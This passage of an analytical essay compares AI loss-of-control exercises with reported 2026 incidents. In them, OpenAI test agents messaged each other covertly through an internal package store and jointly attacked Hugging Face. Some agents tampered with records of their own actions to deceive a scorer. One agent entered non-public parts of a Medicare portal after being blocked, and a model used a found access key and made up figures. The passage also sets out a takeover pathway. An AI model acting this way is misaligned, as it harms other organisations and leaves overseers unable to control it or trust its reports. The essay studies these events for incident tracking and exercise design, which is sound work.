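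METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, on a small scale, to deceive the scorer. METR's investigators had access to over a thousand transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but they relied heavily on AI to read them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators looked mostly at one week in July, and OpenAI's response was outside their scope, so the account of what leaders knew comes only from OpenAI.

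With hindsight, each of the two methods helps explain part of this. OpenAI gave its agents access to an internal store of software packages so they could install what they needed, but the agents also used it to leave each other messages. Someone who listed everything that access made possible, as the playbook recommends, might have foreseen the messaging. An STPA analyst would pay more attention to 27 June, when the alert worked but didn't lead anyone to stop the test.

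In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns against relaxing containment before removing the threat, because the situation then returns to where it was. He was writing about catastrophic incidents, but much the same happened here on a small scale when OpenAI cleared the agents' messages and resumed testing.

### The Medicare breach

An earlier breach, on 18 June, came to light much later. OpenAI was testing an internal model on a task that involved finding information about public spending on medicines. When Australian government sites blocked the model's agent, it got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found that it accessed personal information.

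Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tip-offs, where staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The total delay was therefore

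55 days to detect + 29 days to notify + 9 days to reach the prime minister's office = 93 days

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Each delay has a different remedy. A government could measure the last delay by sending a realistic warning to the same mailbox and timing how long it takes to reach a minister.

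KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) also reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he assumed there were commercial reasons for the agent's interest in medicine spending. OpenAI described the work as an internal evaluation.

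The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, issued a public notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July. By then an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system, and the government would not learn of it for almost seven weeks.

### What the exercises had anticipated

Information arrived late in practice, as it had in the exercises. In Robot Insurgency, the principals learned after a week that AI agents had attacked them. In the real break-in at Hugging Face, nobody connected the attack with OpenAI until nine days after it began. The players had also wanted to know who owned the agents, what the agents were trying to do and whether the attack was an accident. Hugging Face and the Australian government both had to ask similar questions.

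This only modestly supports the exercises, because anyone familiar with computer intrusions could have made the same prediction. Most intrusions begin with uncertainty about who is responsible and why. The surprises are more useful to designers.

The developer didn't know it was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face whether it might be a victim. In the board exercise, by contrast, a worried engineer points to the right model in a memo from the start. A designer could instead have a stranger complain to the company about an attack that nobody inside has connected with its model.

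The agents' goal also differed from those in the games. The AI in the AI Futures exercise may have the goal of surviving or gaining power, while the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. A player told to pass a test might never think of breaking into another company, and the other players might not take the AI seriously as a threat.

The games usually have one player for each AI or faction. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents with different tasks formed a group that nobody had planned, and some risked failing their own task to help the others. This gives some support for treating many copies as one faction. But the agents also interfered with each other, and one complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause.

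Finally, the Medicare breach was long over when the government learned of it, through an email about a website that most ministers had probably never used. A designer who wants an ambiguous opening could start the exercise with a similar email and measure how long the players take to ask whether the same agent has accessed any other systems.

### Keeping track of incidents

Comparing more scenarios with real events requires a reliable record of those events. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, together with six cases. In one, a model found an access key online and used it without permission, and when it still couldn't get the figures a user wanted, it made them up. In another, agents exchanged messages through an internal software repository, much as they had before the Hugging Face attack.

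IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These priorities are sensible for researchers, but they make the cases a poor sample. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. A rise in the number of reports could mean that agents are behaving worse or that the company is looking harder.

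Under the framework, the company also decides what to publish. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. The first six reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this was because cases that affect other organisations go through a slower process.

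Public records such as the AI Incident Database can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed. The database's entry for the Medicare breach, for example, is based on news reports. A law could require disclosure, but its coverage would depend on how it defined an incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States would require reports only of certain serious events, and only when they happen outside structured testing. Both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents began inside OpenAI's tests, so a company could argue that neither qualified.

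The most useful entries for checking scenarios would record when an incident began, who noticed it, when they told the people affected, and what stopped it. They would also include how many runs the developer had searched, because six cases in a thousand runs would suggest a much more common problem than six in a billion.

### How much of a scenario the incidents test

The incidents provide evidence about parts of a scenario, but not about takeover. They show that agents can break out of a test environment, cooperate without permission and attack other organisations before their developer understands what is happening. In the six-step chain, they are most relevant to whether a company would notice a problem with its model. They provide no evidence that executives would come to depend on a model's advice or that managers would rewrite its successor's instructions to suit the model.

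Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating models were known for six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. This is her personal judgement of how close the incident was to a takeover, not of how likely one is. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company within six months. That deployment could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's security and gradually gain control of its operations, while governments and armed forces came to depend on the same systems.

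Her first step is close to what has already happened, though these agents made little effort to hide from people. The later steps depend on how much companies and governments hand over to AI and whether they notice in time, and the incidents provide little evidence about either.

The evidence so far suggests that people would keep control at the last step of the chain. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after the alert of 19 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. It then found another saved version still in use, which it shut down on 29 July. Only a few OpenAI staff had been using the main model, and no hospital depended on it. The company in the board exercise would have to shut down a model that its customers used every day.
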